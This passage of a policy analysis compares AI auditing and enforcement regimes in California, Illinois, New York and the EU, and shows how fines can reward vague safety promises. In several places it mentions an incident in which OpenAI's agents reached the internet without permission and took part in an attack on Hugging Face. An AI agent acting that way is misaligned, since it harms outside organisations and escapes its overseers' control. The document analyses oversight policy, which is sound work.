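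The state is suing two OpenAI entities, and the unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

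To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state has to compare the company's conduct with its statements, so a company that said less about safety would be harder to sue on that claim. A company can't avoid the suit's other claim, nuisance, by promising less, because that claim concerns the danger itself.

### Auditors in California, Illinois and New York

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary, and the text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes clear that no developer has to hire one of these auditors.

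An auditor may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The hope of being hired again still affects auditors, as it does private certifiers of management systems. Each auditor proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for approval, so a developer might be able to choose the auditor whose methods suit it best.

Approved auditors must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not report what they found at any company. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat an audit under an approved standard as relevant but not conclusive. This gives careful companies a reason to pay for an audit, even though skipping one carries no penalty.

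The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only people on a state register may sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or other interest would impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

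Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, so developers there will no longer choose whether an outsider examines them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI backed both laws, which The Next Web describes as stronger than SB 53.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for the source code or for access through the software interface that customers use. California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable right to test a model.

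Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the code of practice.

| | California, SB 53 | California, SB 813 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
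| Conduct compared with | The law's reporting duties and the company's own framework | Standards and methods that an approved auditor uses | The law's duties, with the code as one way to meet them |
| Who checks | The Attorney General | An auditor the company hires | The Commission's AI Office, which can use outside experts |
| Access | Company reports, whistleblowers and legal demands | Whatever the company agrees to | Documents, the model and its source code |
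| Who pays | The state | The company | The Commission, for its own evaluations |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | Not necessarily any findings about a company | A summary from the company, where necessary |
| Cost of a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The European Commission has the best access and can impose the largest penalties, but it still relies partly on companies' own rules. Under the code, each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can object that these criteria are too weak to meet the legal duty to reduce serious risks, whereas California has to accept a weak framework as long as it covers the required topics.

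### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the companies described it as a "statement of principles" and agreed to keep "robust internal controls". It also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it would not be fined, but could damage its reputation and its relations with the government.

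In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company over a long period. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see problems as they develop. Someone with continuous access to OpenAI's records might have noticed in May that its agents were reaching the internet, whereas the outside review after the attack covered only one week in July.

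Evaluators' independence will depend on the terms they work under. An evaluator needs to be able to publish without the company's approval and to stay on after criticising it. The source of its money and tools matters too. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Without free credit, a non-profit might not have been able to read so many records, but funding from someone else would be safer.

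Long contact can also weaken an evaluator's judgement. People who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see its compromises as reasonable, or hope to work there. The company could rotate evaluators to reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

### Why fines can reward vague promises

A company that faces fines for breaking its own promises can keep them better or make them harder to break. Its expected cost is roughly:

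expected fine = number of breaches × share detected × chance of proving a breach × fine

Suppose Brindle promises to finish a specific set of tests before each release and breaks the promise four times a year. The state detects half of the breaches, has a 90 per cent chance of proving each one it detects, and fines Brindle $1 million for each one it proves. Brindle's expected fines are $1.8 million a year. If it hired more testers and broke its promise only once a year, they would fall to $450,000.

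Brindle could instead promise to run the tests "where appropriate". If that cut the chance of proving a breach to 10 per cent, its expected fines for four breaches a year would be $200,000. This wording would save Brindle more than hiring the testers would, and would cost almost nothing. Doubling the fine would strengthen the incentive to use vague wording, because the saving from it would also double, from $1.6 million to $3.2 million. Catching every breach instead of half would have the same effect.

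Other pressures discourage vagueness. Customers, journalists and outside raters can criticise a weak framework, and a company that wants a reputation for safety has reason to be specific. But SB 53 adds a penalty for being specific without adding a reward. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions. The law was not yet in force at the time, so its fines can't explain that wording, but they do give companies a reason to keep it.

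A fixed outside standard removes this incentive, because a company can't reword a rule that someone else wrote. But the companies have most of the expertise, so they are likely to have a large say in the standard's text. Under SB 813, the working groups that help the state identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with experts in AI safety. Competitors may limit one another's attempts to gain an advantage, but they share an interest in a standard they can all easily meet.

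A fixed standard can also go out of date. OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, and ten months later it was relying on substitute tests for one of its categories. A standard that took three years to write would probably contain more outdated rules, and no single company could correct them.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is for the law to specify which questions a framework must answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that could have meant requiring OpenAI to define long-range autonomy, name its tests and state what it would do if the tests were inconclusive. The company would still choose its answers, so legislators wouldn't have to predict the right threshold. A company could give precise but overly lenient answers, though outsiders would at least be able to see that.

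The law could also require a company that can't reliably test for a dangerous ability to assume that its model has it, as OpenAI did for cyber capability. Companies would then no longer benefit from having poor tests. But they could have to pay for safeguards that many models don't need, and they might respond by leaving the ability out of their frameworks. The rule would therefore work only if the law also listed the abilities that every framework must cover.

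The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before releasing the model. A law could require companies to file any new interpretation of their rules with the regulator before they test a model, when they don't yet know which interpretation will suit them. Developers would object that this slows releases and that they can't foresee every ambiguity. An exception for unforeseeable ambiguities would be reasonable, but companies could overuse it.

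Compulsory audits like those in Illinois make it more likely that someone finds a breach. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the audits give companies more reason to word their frameworks vaguely. An early version of SB 813 took another approach, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as audits against an "advanced safety standard". The law as signed does not include these audits.

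Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge the quality of auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with audits of company accounts. The comparison supports registering auditors, but it also supports Bennett's objection, because financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and AI auditors have few equivalents. Waiting for complete standards would also have a drawback, because auditors learn what to measure partly by doing audits.

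To make auditors more independent, a state could assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. But few auditors know frontier models well, and developers would worry about giving their secrets to someone they had not chosen. Even a simple register is expensive to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. A levy on large developers could cover this, but the auditors would still have no fixed limit to measure against.

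OpenAI's proposal would extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But OpenAI defines an incident narrowly, as conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An agent that reached the internet without permission but attacked nobody might not count. A broader definition would give regulators earlier warnings, but they would need staff to read many reports of harmless events.
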